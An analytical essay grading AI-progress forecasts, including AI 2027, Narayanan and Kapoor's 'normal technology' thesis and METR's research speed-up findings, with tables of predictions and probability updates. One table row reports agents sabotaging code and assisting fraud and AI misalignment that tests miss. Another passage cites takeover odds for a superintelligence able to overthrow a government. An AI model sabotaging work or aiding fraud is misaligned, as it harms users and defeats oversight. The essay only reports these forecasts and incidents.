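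Naam's comparison is much less favourable to the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success are 111 times as long as those OpenAI has measured on its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 111 amounts to a delay of more than two years, though requests that no agent could complete may explain part of the gap.

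Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. At 65–75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, an event it places six months away takes eight or nine months.

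Kokotajlo uses these grades to adjust his forecast, stretching or compressing the rest of the scenario to match the pace of events so far. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This is a sensible way to correct dates, but it makes the scenario hard to refute, since slow progress only postpones the takeoff. Kokotajlo allows that events could go in a different direction entirely. It would help if he said in advance what that would look like, for example uplift that stops growing for a year while computing power keeps rising.

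### The joint essay a year later

The joint essay of November 2025 is a fairer test because the people on both sides all signed it. Most of its claims extend to 2028 or 2029, so these grades are provisional.

| Claim in the joint essay | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most benchmarks may saturate by 2027 or 2028 | METR has already run short of long tasks | On track |
| AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029 | GPT-6 Astra completes about 73% of tasks on a test of computer use | Holds so far |
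| Before strong AGI, AI won't work alone for long periods | Models finish some tasks that take a person a week | Wrong for coding |
| Before strong AGI, research speeds up, but not dramatically | Roughly doubled pace at Anthropic, no significant change at Google DeepMind | In doubt |
| AI won't independently discover new science by early 2029 | OpenAI's Astra settled half of a well-known open problem | Probably already wrong in mathematics |
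| AI spreads gradually through the economy | US businesses using AI rose from 18% to 25% in a year | Holds |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | It hasn't, but the fast side no longer agrees | Open |
| AI stays misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | Agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud in summer 2026 | Holds |

The claims about how people use AI have done well, but those about what AI can do have done badly. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say their thesis predicts this pattern. But they also signed the claims about AI working alone and discovering new science, and after one year both claims look too cautious.

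The *AI 2027* forecasters signed the same claims in 2025, but they have since withdrawn from the most important one, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They had agreed with it "only barely". A footnote recorded their view that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last steps towards it were slow. If METR is right about Anthropic, research is speeding up while people still do most jobs, which fits that footnote better than the main text.

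### What Narayanan said would change his mind

Ajeya Cotra suggested several possible observations to Narayanan in their April 2025 interview, and he added some of his own. Cotra and Narayanan settled on these as especially telling:

- A general-purpose personal assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026, can send emails and book flights, and is good enough that Narayanan would want to use it.
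- An agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers produce mostly in the lab.
- Evidence from inside AI companies that staff defer to AI across broad areas, with AI working at the level of a team leader, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money.

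He said the assistant would "significantly change my evaluation", and that deference inside the companies would be "really strong evidence". He also said that if the balance in computer security shifted towards attackers as models improved, he would accept that some AI capabilities are too dangerous to develop without a pause for defence.

The assistant will probably not exist by the deadline, the end of December 2026. One that handles email and calendars is close, but agents cannot yet dependably book flights on ordinary websites. Narayanan is therefore keeping to his own condition by not changing his mind on this point. The condition's weakness is that he judges whether it has been met, since it depends partly on whether he would want to use the product.

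The expensive agent would be easier to test, because a small team could give an agent a very large budget, let it check each step several times, and have independent judges grade a few thousand bookings. Narayanan said in 2025 that he had seen nothing to suggest extra computing power alone would solve reliability.

Robots offer some evidence on skills developed in the lab. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little practice to fit a part onto a moving cart, but it did so only in simulation, and Narayanan's condition requires a real-world capability. A similar result with as little practice on a real production line in 2027 would come close to meeting that condition.

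METR spent weeks inside Anthropic, the closest anyone has come to the view from inside that Cotra imagined. Its assessment found people working much faster with AI, but did not find the broad deference that Narayanan had in mind.

Narayanan later predicted that even complete task automation would bring no discontinuity, which makes his condition about deference harder to apply. The prediction and the condition are consistent if choosing a team's priorities or approving its spending counts as work between tasks, which he expects people to keep doing. A company could then automate every task its staff can specify and still not meet his condition. It would meet the condition only when staff let AI decide what to do next, and few companies publish figures on that.

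AI as Normal Technology concedes that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would make its thesis more likely to be wrong, but this concession has a similar problem. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling RSI "achievable in the lab" without expecting it to overturn his framework by itself, so if a company announces RSI in 2027, he could accept the announcement and keep the thesis. His September note is more useful. In it he says that the balance of control between people and AI could break under "full RSI", a closed research loop without people, and outsiders could look for such a loop.

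The slow-diffusion side has said less about the acceleration at Anthropic than about other recent findings, such as METR's tests of models' judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to finish a book on their framework in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. The book would be a natural place to state what evidence would change their minds, and by what dates.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have not published a list like Narayanan's of what would change their minds, and have relied instead on dated predictions and published models. They have graded the predictions, reported the misses and corrected the graph. Narayanan gave clearer reasons for which he would abandon his view, and has so far had less need to act on them. Both sides have also loosened a test after the fact. Sixteen months after publishing the scenario, the forecasters added the assumption of no slowdown. Narayanan loosened his test by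 treating recursive self-improvement as compatible with slow diffusion.

### Revisions by people outside the two teams

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). If no such superintelligence exists by November 2027, that will be only weak evidence against him, since he thought that outcome more likely.

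Dwarkesh Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. He has since revised his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks it "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

Some of the best-explained revisions came from Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt works. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author admits having expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long, and possibly over 100. The author concluded that AI was further along and would improve faster that year. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons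 seemed two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, a far smaller gap than Naam's. Numbers like these are easier to check against later results than a general statement that AI has been more impressive than expected.

Redwood Research has also tried to make other people's forecasts testable. Its post *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic with making a prediction, but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. The post supplies a more precise version, describes what would have to happen along the way, and argues that the prediction, whose deadline is now only months away, is unlikely to come true.

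Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, had expected a sharper disagreement. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, the event is 2.5 times as likely on his view as on Erdil's, and its absence is about 0.6 times as likely. A reader who was 25% confident in Kokotajlo's view would move to 45% if the event happened and 17% if it didn't, so even an intelligence explosion before 2029 would not settle much between the two men.

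Erdil also predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He is sceptical about full automation, so these predictions coming true would be no reason to adopt the fast forecast, but if they fail, that would suggest even he expects too much.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

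Tadepalli revised in the other direction. Within weeks of publishing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, Tadepalli became less comfortable with them. One reason was a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times per researcher. The earlier explainer had assumed a speed-up of 7 times for Anthropic, which would mean the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than lose its best models.

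These figures follow from the assumption that doubling each researcher's speed is about as valuable as quadrupling the number of researchers. A speed-up of 7 is then equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers. The average of 12 in Anthropic's informal polls would be equivalent to 144 times as many, so the company would give up more than 99% of its researchers rather than AI. Few people would agree to that, which is a good reason to distrust the polls. But OpenAI's question compares new models with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so 1.3 understates AI's total benefit.

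Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose recent models have caught up in public tests even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research decided who was ahead, Google should have fallen further behind. It may still trail on unreleased models.

### Whether one report justified so large a change

A reader who fully trusted the August model should have doubted METR's result. The model implied at most a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold. To make such a speed-up more likely than not, METR's findings would have to be at least 24 times as probable if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. METR's evidence is probably weaker than that, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3-fold and attributed only part of the total to AI.

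However, the forecasters had good reason not to trust their model fully. Lifland had forecast later dates than an earlier model gave because that model might contain mistakes, and events had supported him. If a reader gave the August model a 50% chance of being sound, and a speed-up of this size a 30% chance if the model was unsound, the prior probability of the speed-up would be 17%. If METR's findings are seven times as probable with such a speed-up as without it, that probability rises to 59%.

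| Trust in the August model | Prior chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up | After evidence with a ratio of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 23% |
| 75% | 11% | 45% |
| 50% | 17% | 59% |
| 25% | 24% | 68% |

The ratio of 7 is a guess, and the redactions make it hard to improve on.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods that gave similar dates, but most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so if something about Anthropic makes its progress look faster than it is, most of them will share the error. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

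Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The forecast of SAR in 2027 depends mainly on the first conclusion, and the forecast of TED-AI before 2028 depends on both.

The forecasters' numbers imply a lot of confidence in that second step. If a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and assumes that TED-AI does not come before SAR, then TED-AI must follow by the end of 2027 in 71% of the cases in which SAR arrives (0.5 / 0.7). With a 65% chance of TED-AI, the top of their range, that figure rises to 93%. As Tadepalli argued, METR's findings provide little evidence about that step. They can justify a much earlier date for SAR, but a 65% chance of TED-AI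 before 2028 has to rest mostly on what the forecasters already believed about takeoff.
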